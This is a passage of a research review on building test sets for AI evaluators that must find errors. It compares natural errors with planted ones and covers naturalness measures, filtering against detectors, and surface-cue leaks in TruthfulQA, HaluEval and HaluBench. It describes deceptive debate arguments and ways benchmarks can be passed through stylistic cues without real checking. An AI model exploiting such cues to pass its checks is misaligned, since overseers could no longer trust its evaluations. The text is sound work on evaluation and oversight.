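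These flaws may also not be natural. The researchers told the models which answer to defend, so half of the arguments support the wrong answer. Because the models were assigned an answer rather than asked to find the right one, their errors may resemble a dishonest debater's more than honest mistakes. Such errors suit research on debate, but only Adversarial MedQA meets the strict standard.

### Bugs that nobody asked for

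In software, researchers can get unintended errors with much less reading. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, told an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to choose a new feature for an existing Python project and add it without breaking anything. The feature had to involve related changes in at least two files. They ran the project's own tests, and if any failed, they kept the code as a bug. For comparison, they also told the agent to plant subtle bugs.

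Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the planted bugs but only 41.4% of the accidental ones, and GPT-5 showed a similar gap. Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models they tried, but GPT-4o repaired more of them (18.5%) than of the planted ones (13.4%). These figures are only indirect evidence about detection, because a model that repairs a bug starts with a report describing it.

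The accidental bugs came in a mix of types close to that of real projects, while the planted ones were mostly problems with shared or stale data. The instructions for planting had suggested exactly those problems, however, so a different prompt might have produced a different mix. In size, the planted bugs are much closer to real ones:

| Average per bug | Real bugs from GitHub | Planted bugs | Accidental bugs |
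|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the code change, in tokens | 394 | 435 | 4,376 |
| Files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added | 5.6 | 12.4 | 415.9 |

A reviewer who distrusted every large change would therefore do well on the accidental bugs, unless the test also included equally large features that broke nothing.

A failing test doesn't always mean the code is wrong, either. In one of the paper's examples of a bug, a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast. In another, the agent had apparently added a category to a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because the list of categories was longer than expected.

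Sonwane and colleagues also offer evidence from training. They took a model with 32 billion parameters that could fix 49.9% of a standard set of 500 real bugs, and trained it further on successful repairs of accidental bugs. Its score rose to 51.9%, a gain of about ten bugs, while the same amount of training on planted bugs left it at 49.9%. Training a smaller model on accidental bugs lowered its score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%, so these results are weak support for the idea that accidental bugs are more realistic.

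*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a mix of the two approaches. One agent plants a bug, and another tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new bug. The failed repair is a natural mistake, although it started from a planted one.

### Errors that someone has already caught

A natural flaw gets into a test only after a person or a program has found it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested critics partly on ChatGPT's coding answers in which a human rater had pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were easier for people to spot than bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose, and less severe on average. The researchers' explanation is that the natural bugs had been "already caught by a person once". Errors taken from withdrawn scientific papers have also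 been caught before.

In an invented example, a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and human readers catch 40 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. If a test uses only the 50 errors that readers caught, an evaluator that finds 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones will find 39 of them, a score of 78%. Its true rate on all 100 errors is 60%, so the test overstates the evaluator's ability even though every error in it is natural.

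This complicates Mahmud's finding that AI reviewers miss more real bugs than planted ones, because the real bugs were ones that tests had found. How hard natural flaws seem to detect depends partly on who or what found them.

The errors that nobody caught cause a different problem, because they stay in the collection labeled as correct. McAleese and colleagues' critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. A test that relied on those ratings would count each discovery as a false alarm, so the missing labels would lower the best evaluators' scores the most. Planting a flaw doesn't remove these unmarked errors, but McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they worried that contractors would struggle to spot important problems a critic had missed.

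### How quickly natural collections age

A natural collection contains the errors of the models available when it was made. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model for mathematical reasoning, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. In both cases, the task was to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by accepting everything. The weaker checkers accepted nearly every solution on Hard2Verify.

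ProcessBench's age explains only part of the drop, since Hard2Verify also has harder problems. But a developer who trusted the ProcessBench score in 2025 would have badly overestimated how well this model could check the best mathematical work of that year. ProcessBench was also becoming easy for stronger evaluators. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini. Hard2Verify will age in the same way, because its solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have successors.

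Better models also make fewer mistakes to collect. Sonwane and colleagues expect their method to become less effective if the agent stops introducing bugs when it adds features, and they suggest having a weaker model write the features instead. That would maintain the supply of bugs, but they would come from the weaker model rather than the stronger one.

By 2024, grade-school mathematics had become too easy to produce errors in strong models, so Kamoi and colleagues designed three tasks to make models fail. One was to write a mathematics problem that met a list of requirements. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama 2 70B in about 80%, and 14 experts spent 90 hours labelling the results. In another task, models had to decide whether a factual question was answerable, and the researchers had used GPT-4 to add false details to some of the questions. The models made the errors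 on their own, but in response to inputs that the researchers had designed to cause them.

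## The case for planted flaws made to look natural

The main benefit of planting a flaw is having a known error in a known place, and some researchers want that benefit without the traces that an edit leaves. They expect these traces to be easier to fix than the problems of natural collections, because a researcher can rewrite a stiff sentence but can't recover errors that nobody caught. In *HalluPeer*, a study of false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a further reason. They settle for a controlled set of plausible errors because they can't observe the real distribution of errors well enough to copy it.

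A planted flaw can look unnatural in its wording or in the kind of error it is. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) gives examples of both from software. An injected bug may use variable names that are obviously machine-generated, or it may move data around in a way that doesn't fit the rest of the code. Renaming the variables wouldn't fix the odd data flow.

### How to measure naturalness

The simplest way to check whether planted flaws look natural is to show people a mixture of planted and natural flaws and ask which are which. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience did this for bugs, using the fix and the error log. They were right in 55.17% of 377 answers, which is close to guessing. They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones.

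Both of those percentages are necessary. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 model-written programs (84%) for students' work. That figure alone doesn't show that they could tell the difference between students' programs and the model's, because annotators who thought every program came from a student would have produced 100%.

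AI judges can make many more comparisons. *WitnessGym* (2026) had two of them try to tell 700 planted bugs from 700 historical ones in the same software projects. A result near chance would mean little if the judges couldn't recognise a crude fake, so the researchers also added conspicuous artefacts to 100 of the planted bugs and required at least 80% accuracy on those. They treated accuracy between 45% and 55% as equivalent to chance, and concluded that their planted bugs resemble real ones. But they had matched the two groups by edit size, so the result can't show whether planted bugs are naturally the right size.

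Researchers can also compare surprisal. If a response has *n* tokens and a model gives token *t* the probability *p*ₜ, the average surprisal is

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ₜ.

Planting a flaw may barely change a response's average surprisal. Suppose a model gives "300" a probability of 0.9 and "450" a probability of 0.001. Replacing "300" with "450" raises the surprisal of that token from 0.1 to 6.9, but raises the average over a 40-token response by only 0.17. The highest surprisal in the response is therefore worth comparing too.

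Planted flaws should be compared with natural flaws, since these can be improbable too. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation, cites 2023 work in which the probability a model gave to its own translation often revealed natural errors about as well as more complex measures did. Making every planted flaw as predictable as correct text would remove a clue that real errors contain.

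A classifier trained to separate planted from natural flaws may pick up differences that people miss. With equal numbers of each, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is

½(1 + *D*),

where *D* is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A true accuracy of 55% therefore means that *D* is at least 0.1. It could be much larger, because the classifier may simply be poor.

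High accuracy in telling planted flaws from natural ones is a warning, but it doesn't prove that results on planted flaws are useless. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a network separated real images from synthetic ones with very high confidence, even though the researchers had matched what the images showed. When two distributions are that distinct, a model can be right about the synthetic images and wrong about the real ones, and a test on synthetic images would not reveal the problem. The researchers deliberately trained such a model. But when they trained models only on synthetic images, errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together, with an *r*² of up to 0.92.

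A collection can also leave out most kinds of error even if each item looks natural. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), which is about planting bugs to check software tests, therefore measures two rates. The coupling rate is the share of planted bugs that closely resemble a real bug. The real bug detection rate is the share of real bugs whose failure at least one planted bug reproduces. If 900 of 1,000 planted bugs imitate the same 10 out of 100 real bugs, and the rest imitate nothing, the coupling rate is 90% but the planted bugs cover only 10% of the real ones.

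*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) measures how closely planted bugs resemble real ones with the Ochiai coefficient, which in this field usually compares the tests that two bugs cause to fail. The coefficient is the number of tests that both bugs break, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that each bug breaks. If a planted bug breaks 4 tests, a real one breaks 9, and 3 tests are broken by both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Prose has no such tests, so someone has to sort planted and natural errors into types and compare the lists. Both methods need a sample of natural flaws.

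### Experts revise a model's draft

The most expensive way to make flaws look natural is to have experts rewrite them. Recchia and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of 191 very hard science questions in FindTheFlaws. For each question, GPT-4 drafted a correct solution in numbered steps and a deceptive one that argued for a wrong answer. Twenty experts, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, then worked on the drafts.

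Under the instructions, errors had to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and check the sums with a calculator. Each flawed solution also needed a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The experts changed 165 of the flawed drafts and accepted 33 as they were. In 19 cases the researchers also changed the answer options, mostly because the experts couldn't build a good enough case for any of the existing wrong ones.

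The experts changed 83% of GPT-4's flawed drafts, which suggests that the drafts were rarely good enough by themselves. They revised or rewrote only 45 of the 191 correct solutions (24%), so signs of expert editing are a possible cue that a solution is flawed. An evaluator that could recognise expert editing in a GPT-4 text would have an advantage unrelated to its understanding of the science. Asking the experts to reword the correct solutions to a similar extent would remove that advantage.

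Rewriting can also make the error harder to locate. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the official one for 73.8% of the GPQA items and 92.6% of the Modified TheoremQA items, where the planted flaw is a change to an existing solution. A whole argument for a wrong answer may go wrong in several places, or gradually, which removes some of the benefit of planting the flaw.

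Recchia and colleagues built Modified TheoremQA from 187 university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and science, that came with solutions by experts. They split each solution into numbered sentences, then had GPT-4 write a corrupted version and describe the error, its location, the wrong answer it led to and its effect on the solution. They checked all of this by hand, revised it where necessary and kept 95 problems. They dropped the others because the original data contained mistakes, the solution was too brief to verify, or GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the corrupted solutions they kept reach the right answer by coincidence, so an evaluator that checks only the answer would pass them.

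### Keeping the bugs that a model missed

Another approach is to plant many flaws with little effort and keep the ones that are hard to detect. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues took human-written programs from programming competitions and asked GPT-4 to put a subtle bug into each. They ran the competitions' tests to confirm that the altered programs failed. Then they asked GPT-4 whether each program solved its problem, and selected 325 bugs that it had missed. The dataset pairs another 325 problems with correct human-written programs.

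Two programmers checked every program. A university lecturer decided the 32 cases where they disagreed with each other or with the original label. The researchers dropped two problems because the output depended on the Python version.

This procedure removes any bug that GPT-4 could recognise, whether from its logic or from a trace of the edit. But it makes the remaining bugs hard only for GPT-4 and similar evaluators. Human programmers reached 98.4% accuracy on the finished set. Part of the difference between them and GPT-4 may come from the task, because the programmers had to supply a test case that a faulty program would fail, whereas GPT-4 only had to give and explain a verdict.

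### An injector and a detector that can't see the picture

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of selection in a loop. It tests how well models find false details in long image descriptions. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the descriptions, and people corrected the mistakes while keeping the original sentences and vocabulary as far as possible, so the corrected text still reads like the model's.

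A model called the injector (Gemini-3-Flash) then adds errors. It looks for words where a mistake would be easy to make, proposes replacements that fit the context, chooses the best one for each place and tags the words it has changed. A second model, the detector (GPT-5.2), reads the result without the tags or the image. Anything it catches must be suspicious from the text alone, such as a contradiction or a physically unlikely detail. The researchers remove those errors, tell the injector which ones the detector caught and why, and have it try again.

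They ran this for two rounds, because a third made no difference. With the image available, GPT-5.2's F1 score, which combines the share of planted words found with the share of marked words that were planted, fell from 0.63 with no filtering to 0.48 after one round and 0.43 after two. GPT-5.2 had also been the detector, so its score could have dropped because the filtering left the errors it tends to miss. But Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no part in the filtering, dropped almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.39. The loop evidently removed errors that were easy for both models, though natural errors are still far harder to find than the planted ones that survive.

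The method depends on withholding information that the detector would need to recognize the flaw. A false description of a picture can contain no clue that it is false, so a detector without the picture should fail. In a mathematical solution, however, the evidence against a wrong step is usually in the solution itself. A capable detector that reads only the text would then catch the flaw by checking the mathematics, and the loop would delete the very errors the test is meant to cover. For mathematical solutions, the detector would have to be too weak to check the mathematics, like the surface-only baselines described earlier.

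### Rewriting the passage instead of naming the flaw

Sometimes the trace is easier to avoid than to remove. In the first version of the climate-policy audit by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the detection rate was 1.000 because the planted sentences contained the detector's own search phrases. The studies it audits compare how an outcome changed in places with and without a policy. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. One of the original planted sentences stated, in technical terms, that the groups had already been diverging before the policy began, which few economists would write about their own study.

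Zhang and colleagues replaced these sentences with two kinds of structural change. For an *omission*, they deleted the section, figure or table that supplied the evidence for an assumption. For a *commission*, they rewrote a section to present a faulty design as if it were sound. One rewritten study puts all provinces and years into a single standard regression even though the provinces adopted the policy at different times. To recognize the flaw, an evaluator has to know why this can distort the estimate.

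The keyword detector missed every flaw of commission because the rewritten passages still contained the vocabulary of a sound study. It caught only two flaws, both omissions. It missed other omissions because the same words appeared elsewhere. For example, deleting the section on placebo tests still left the word "placebo" in another section.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, running on GPT-4o, showed the opposite pattern. On a larger set of 33 flaws, it caught 89% of the commissions but only 45% of the omissions. When it missed an omission, it had usually found no relevant passage and gave no verdict. So a single detection rate for planted flaws would depend heavily on how many of each kind the researchers planted.

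Deleting a section adds no suspicious wording, but it makes the study shorter. It doesn't make the conclusion false, since the trends may have been similar even if the evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe omissions as a test of sensitivity to missing support. They also designed the list of assumptions, the catalogue of flaws and the planting method together, and say the detection rates are best read as a check of internal consistency.

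### Matching the style of real answers

If a model writes the flawed responses and people or another model wrote the correct ones, the two groups may differ in tone and length throughout. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove this difference automatically. They gave a model batches of correct answers and asked it to list their stylistic features. It then merged the lists, batch by batch, into a short set of guidelines. A second prompt combined these guidelines with a description and an example of the intended error. The model wrote several candidates, and a judge model chose the one that was most clearly wrong and most plausible.

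The style guidelines brought the flawed answers 7% to 12% closer to the correct ones on average, by three statistical measures of distance between collections of text, but made them only slightly harder to detect. Detectors trained on such data had an average F1 of 0.917 on flawed answers made without the guidelines and 0.908 on those made with them. Leaving out the instructions about the kind of error had a much larger effect, raising F1 to 0.973. In this experiment, the choice of error did more than the wording to make flaws hard to find, though trained detectors still found nearly all of them.

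Xie and colleagues matched flawed answers to correct ones rather than to natural mistakes. This is the right choice for testing whether an evaluator can find the error itself. To predict how an evaluator will perform in use, researchers should match planted flaws to natural mistakes, including any stylistic habits that come with them.

In later work, researchers take more care to put errors where they would make sense. Lin and colleagues label each sentence of a peer review by its purpose, such as judging the experiments or commenting on clarity. They prefer to change numbers in sentences about experiments and avoid doing so in comments on clarity, where a wrong figure would look out of place. One model call checks that the chosen error suits the sentence before another makes the edit.

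They also tested whether their trained detectors had merely learned patterns specific to Qwen3-32B, the model that planted the errors. When two other models planted the errors instead, detection scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which is good evidence against a cue specific to Qwen's wording. But a cue that comes from the shared instructions and list of error types would still be present with a different model.

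### Letting the consequences follow

A natural mistake usually affects the steps that follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) plants errors using a prompt that specifies exactly one subtle error and no changes to the other steps. But in the prompt's example, two $3 oranges come to $5 instead of $6, and the total also changes from $14 to $13, so it stays consistent with the error.

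In longer solutions, updating the numbers after a planted error isn't enough, because the error can also change which steps a model would take next. Suppose someone plants a sign error partway through a model's solution to a quadratic equation, and the quantity under the square root becomes negative. A model that had made this mistake itself might conclude that the equation has no real solutions. It wouldn't go on to calculate two of them with adjusted numbers.

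The remedy is to cut the response off just after the planted error and have a model write the rest. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for the first half of this procedure, which instructs GPT-5 to write natural-sounding reasoning with an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible point, avoid words such as "mistake", and stop immediately after the error. The paper tests whether reasoning models recover from the error, but someone building a test for evaluators could use the same prompt and keep the continuations in which the model didn't recover. As with Python650, this would favour errors that one model tends to overlook.

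A regenerated response is partly natural, but the researcher still chooses the first error. The later steps fit what *Mycelium* (2026) calls "semi-natural" errors, which are real model errors that researchers provoke by arranging the conditions, for example by withholding a document the model needs. *CECOR* (2026) gives the researcher more control by breaking a factual claim into reasoning steps, changing only one, and recomposing the whole claim as fluent text.

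When later steps build on an error, researchers have to decide which steps count as wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026) marks only the earliest error, because it is hard to say whether a later step that relies on it is itself flawed. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) also marks a later step as wrong if it uses the false statement to reach a new conclusion, and gives that step the same label as the original error. A step that only restates where the reasoning stands counts as correct. This choice can change the result when evaluators are scored on locating errors, since an evaluator that objects only to the final answer gets credit under the *AudioProcessBench* rule but not under the *LSR-Ben* rule.

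### Rejecting typos and claims that nobody can check

Not every edit a model proposes is a usable flaw. In software, some edits change the code without changing what the program does. Lin and colleagues discard edits that leave the meaning of a sentence unchanged. But their filter compares the new sentence only with the old one, so an edit that replaces one true statement about a paper with a different true statement still passes.

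*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter for errors in scientific papers. A program first finds equations, proofs and paragraphs where an error could go. Gemini 3 Flash then writes the changes and, for each one, must explain how a careful reader could show from the paper alone that the new text is wrong. After a program removes duplicates and broken formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each change alongside related passages from the same paper and answers four questions.

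| Question | Answer that rejects the change | What the filter is removing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new text well formed when read alone? | No | Garbled formulas and grammar |
| Is there concrete evidence to judge it against? | No | Claims that a reader can't check |
| Does it contradict that evidence? | No | Changes that may still be true |
| Is the change cosmetic or like a typo? | Yes | Renamed symbols, synonyms and the like |

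The evidence of a flaw may also be in the text itself. For example, if a changed paragraph reports only the best of several runs, a reader can object without looking elsewhere in the paper.

One of the researchers then examined 40 of the surviving changes, 10 from each of four groups, and found 33 valid errors, 2 that were not errors and 5 ambiguous cases. Some problems were mechanical. In one case, the program had selected only the multiplication sign in 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the replacement produced a number with two exponents in a row. In other cases, the new claim lacked support, but nothing in the paper proved it wrong.

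The valid share was lowest for false claims (7 of 10), which are the largest group in the benchmark. Weighting the four groups by size lowers the overall valid share from 82.5% to about 80%. With so few items, the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The examiner also saw the models' explanations of why each change was wrong, which may have made doubtful cases seem more valid.

A filter like this excludes some natural errors, such as a wrong measurement that nothing else in the paper contradicts. Filters can also unintentionally change the mix of errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), another collection of errors planted in scientific papers, the proportions of error types shifted from one filtering stage to the next, and one stage eliminated nearly all implementation errors.

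### One response through the whole process

These methods can work together. In the syrup example, the correct response calculates a dose of 300 mg for a 20 kg child at 15 mg per kg, then converts it to 6 ml. Suppose the question also quoted the leaflet, which gives 15 mg per kg as a single dose, up to four times a day.

| Stage | What happens to the response |
|---|---|
| Choose the kind of error | A sample of the model's own wrong answers shows that it often confuses a single dose with a daily total, so the researcher chooses that |
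| Plant the error | An editing model changes "so each dose is 300 mg" to "so the daily total is 300 mg" and deletes the rest |
| Continue from there | The model that wrote the original adds: "Over four doses, that is 75 mg each. The syrup contains 50 mg per ml, so give 1.5 ml." |
| Check that it is an error | The leaflet contradicts "daily total", and the volume depends on it, so it is neither unprovable nor a typo |
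| Check the wording | A surface-only detector compares a batch of such responses with correct ones |
| Have an expert read it | A pharmacist confirms that 1.5 ml is too little and records "daily total" as the first error |

The arithmetic is now correct and no sentence contradicts another, so an evaluator has to compare the response with the leaflet to find the flaw.

Several drafts would fail. If the editing model wrote that the syrup works within ten minutes, the researcher couldn't check that claim against the question or the leaflet. The researcher would also discard continuations in which the model notices that the leaflet gives the figure for a single dose and corrects itself.

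The wording check would probably also find a problem, because the flawed response is one sentence longer than the original. Choosing a shorter continuation might help. A more reliable solution is to cut off the correct response at the same point, after "each dose is 300 mg", and have the same model continue it too, so that both versions contain regenerated text.

### The blind spots of the filter

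Filtering against a detector removes what that detector notices, whether it is a trace or a real error, so the flaws that remain depend on the detector's weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each find 70 of 100 planted flaws, and a researcher keeps only the 30 that A missed. A now scores zero. If B's misses are unrelated to A's, B finds about 21 of the 30, or 70% as before. But if B comes from the same family as A and overlooks mostly the same things, it may find only 5 and look much worse than an unrelated model with the same overall ability.

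Using several unrelated detectors or leaving the filtering model out of the results would reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues' check with Qwen is useful for the same reason, although agreement between two models can't reveal traces that both miss. Nguyen and colleagues point to a different risk. Models chose and checked the errors in their collection, so it may favour mistakes that stand out to models over those that matter most to human experts.

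### Edits too subtle to be errors

The easiest way to fool a detector is to change something that doesn't matter. Suppose that a share *v* of the edits are not really errors, and that the detector catches a share *d* of the real errors while correctly leaving the others alone. If the researcher keeps only what the detector missed, the wrong labels become concentrated, as they do with a faulty answer key. The share of non-errors is then

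*v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)).

With *v* at 5%, as in Nguyen and colleagues' audit, and *d* at 80%, about 21% of the surviving items are not errors. With a better detector, at *d* = 95%, that share rises to about half. A test may therefore look extremely hard partly because some of its labels are wrong.

Python650 mostly avoids this because the researchers ran each program and saw it fail. For prose, experts need to check the items that remain after filtering, because a sample taken before filtering would greatly underestimate the problem.

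### Natural wording, unnatural errors

The study of simulated Java errors is the clearest evidence that a flaw can look natural without being typical. Annotators mistook most of the model's programs for students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' real ones, by 4.27 to 3.78 on average. The model mostly produced tidy mistakes with a single cause. Of its errors, 46.4% were in the logic of a condition, and another 21.9% were at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step too soon. Real students' errors were messier and more varied. The model's errors scored higher because the rating scale favored errors that looked like one identifiable misconception.

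Relying on high plausibility ratings could therefore lead researchers away from realistic errors, and revising the wording wouldn't help. Other planted flaws are also unusually tidy. Mahmud suggests that a single visible symbol changed in a circuit design is easier to catch than a bug in code that a model wrote to look right.

In Wang and colleagues' collection, the planted errors deliberately have a different mix from the natural ones. The natural errors include 8 about the scene and 1 about the camera, while the planted errors include 86 about the scene and 92 about the camera. The researchers wanted enough examples to test every category, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what an evaluator can't do. To estimate performance in use, they could weight each category by how often it occurs naturally, and the camera errors would then barely affect the estimate.

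Weighting can't add types of error that nobody planted. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) plants four types in code and lists several real ones it leaves out, including off-by-one mistakes. Once someone notices a missing type, adding it may only take another prompt. Errors that don't sit in one place are harder to add. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real reviews may drift from the facts gradually or go wrong through complicated reasoning, and that editing one sentence at a time may not reproduce such errors.

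## Can surface features alone tell flawed responses from correct ones?

In some widely used collections, surface features alone can tell flawed responses from correct ones almost perfectly. The evidence on whether evaluators use these features is more mixed.

In the Story Cloze Test, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between a sensible ending and a wrong one. In 2017, Roy Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the style of the endings, without the stories, and it picked the right ending about 72% of the time. The same people had written both kinds of ending, so the difference in style came from the task of writing something wrong.

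In 2018, researchers found a similar leak in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Namjoo and colleagues recount that classifiers shown only the second sentence were right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Crowd workers had written these sentences to fit a requested label, and words such as "nobody" often marked a contradiction. Another group then found similar leaks across ten collections.

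SWAG (2018) used a language model to write wrong continuations of everyday scenes, and classifiers to filter out the obvious ones. A newer model, BERT, soon came close to human accuracy. HellaSwag (2019) reported that BERT could choose the right SWAG continuation roughly three quarters of the time without seeing the scene, compared with a quarter for random guessing. Its new dataset used a stronger model to write the wrong continuations and BERT to filter them. The best models fell below 48%, while people stayed above 95%. Part of that drop was specific to BERT, which had done the filtering.

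### What a baseline can see

These experiments all left out information that the task should have required. A *partial-input baseline* uses the full wording of a response but not the question or document needed to judge it, whereas the surface-only baselines described earlier use just a few features, such as length.

If a detector that only counts words does well, the test has a cue, but a language model that does well without the question may be using either a cue or facts it learned in training. Anyone can tell that "Canberra is the capital of Canada" is false without seeing the question. The syrup response from earlier sections contains the weight and the dose per kilogram, so hiding the question removes almost no information. For self-contained mathematical reasoning like this, a surface-only baseline is easier to interpret than a language model that doesn't see the question.

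A score near 0.5 rules out only the cues that the particular detector could have used. An answer-only baseline, for example, can miss a mismatch between an answer's format and the question. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to make small changes to correct answers, including answers to questions about company accounts. One question asks for a ratio rounded to two decimal places, and the flawed answer is "3.7%". An evaluator that has read the question can reject this answer for its percent sign and single decimal place, without opening the accounts.

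### TruthfulQA without the questions

*TruthfulQA* (2021) describes a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, with true and false reference answers for each. In the original multiple-choice version, one true answer appeared with four or five false ones.

A short series of yes-or-no rules could in theory choose the true answer on TruthfulQA 79.6% of the time with the question hidden, according to *Gaming TruthfulQA* by Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025). Guessing would give at most 20%. The test's creators explain the weakness in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help score free-form responses. If three options say in different words that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and one says that they remember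 for months, the last one stands out.

The creators responded with a version that has only two options, so neither can be the odd one out. But true and false answers still differ in style. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. They trained a classifier on six features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their average length and the variety of vocabulary. It labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

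For comparison, Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model learned to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and was right 83% of the time. Some of its advantage may come from subtler cues, but some probably comes from its ability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Negation is hard to classify as a cue. When a question assumes something false, "No" is often the right way to begin. Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that negation shouldn't leak so much information about which answers are correct in a general test of truthfulness.

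They also tested the six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, on two new sets of 131 pairs written by a language model. In the first set, the false answers had the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones, and the true answers were short positive statements. The classifier got every pair wrong. The model wrote the second set under instructions to write naturally and not to shape the answers for or against these features. The classifier got 59.5% of those pairs right.

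Classifiers with access to meaning were also vulnerable to these cues. One, also trained on TruthfulQA, used the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It was right on 63.4% of the ordinary pairs but only 26.7% of the reversed ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining it without the TruthfulQA pairs that most strengthened the cues, which left 476 of 790, raised its accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, with little change on the ordinary ones. Five of the nine classifiers of this kind improved clearly on the reversed pairs, and none got clearly worse.

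### The five extra words in HaluEval

*HaluEval* has a much larger leak, which comes from the instructions used to generate its wrong answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a relevant passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer, which could have "about 5 more words" than the right one.

The right answers are so short that wrong ones within that limit could still be about three times as long. ChatGPT's wrong answers also exceeded the limit on average, which explains the gap noted earlier (11.2 words against 2.3). ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then selected the more plausible one, but this selection did not shorten them.

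Namjoo and colleagues report that the same six features separate HaluEval's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.973. The features reach 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with false ones written by a model. Word count alone reaches 0.710 there, so matching the lengths wouldn't remove all the surface cues. On two older collections, BoolQ and PIQA, the six features do barely better than chance.

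Leaks also spread when researchers reuse data. HaluBench, the test collection that Ravi and colleagues released with Lynx, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval. On those items, the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971.

### Twenty-two detectors and a disputed baseline

That reuse undermines one of the broadest attempts to measure how much surface cues matter. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 ways of detecting false statements on six collections. Most of these detectors look for signs of error in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a response, rather than asking a model for a verdict. The study ran all 22 on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on eleven others.

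The paper divides the collections into two types. It says that in four, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contains the answers, while in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model responded freely and someone labelled the result. The paper's baseline, which looks only at word overlap, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. According to the paper, this baseline explains 81% of the variation in the detectors' scores on the first type of collection (*R*² = 0.81) and 8% on the second. The paper concludes that much of the reported progress in detection comes from how researchers built the tests.

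The baseline has a serious flaw, however. Its formula is

score = cos(tfidf(response), tfidf(reference answer)).

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights, with more weight on rarer words. The cosine is 1 if two texts have the same wording and 0 if they share no words. Because the reference is the correct answer, this baseline would do well even on a test with no stylistic cues. For example, one HaluEval question asks for a politician's party. The right answer, "Conservative", matches the reference and scores 1, while the wrong answer, "Labour Party", scores 0. The result from Namjoo and colleagues is better evidence that surface features alone can tell right answers from wrong ones in HaluEval, because their classifier doesn't use the reference.

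Hussain and Kantarcioglu also flag a detector's result as a likely artefact if it falls within 0.05 of the baseline. On HaluEval, where the baseline scores 0.98, this rule would flag even a perfect detector, which would score 1.00. Similar scores don't show that a detector uses the same evidence as the baseline.

Their description of the collections is also doubtful. They say HaluEval puts the right and wrong answers in the same prompt, but in the main test by Li and colleagues, a model sees one answer, chosen at random, and says whether it is false. HaluBench is an even poorer fit for its category, as its creators' own account makes clear:

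| Source of HaluBench items | Number of items | How the false answers arose |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on request |
| Four question-answering collections | 4,000 | GPT-4o altered correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made the mistakes while responding normally |

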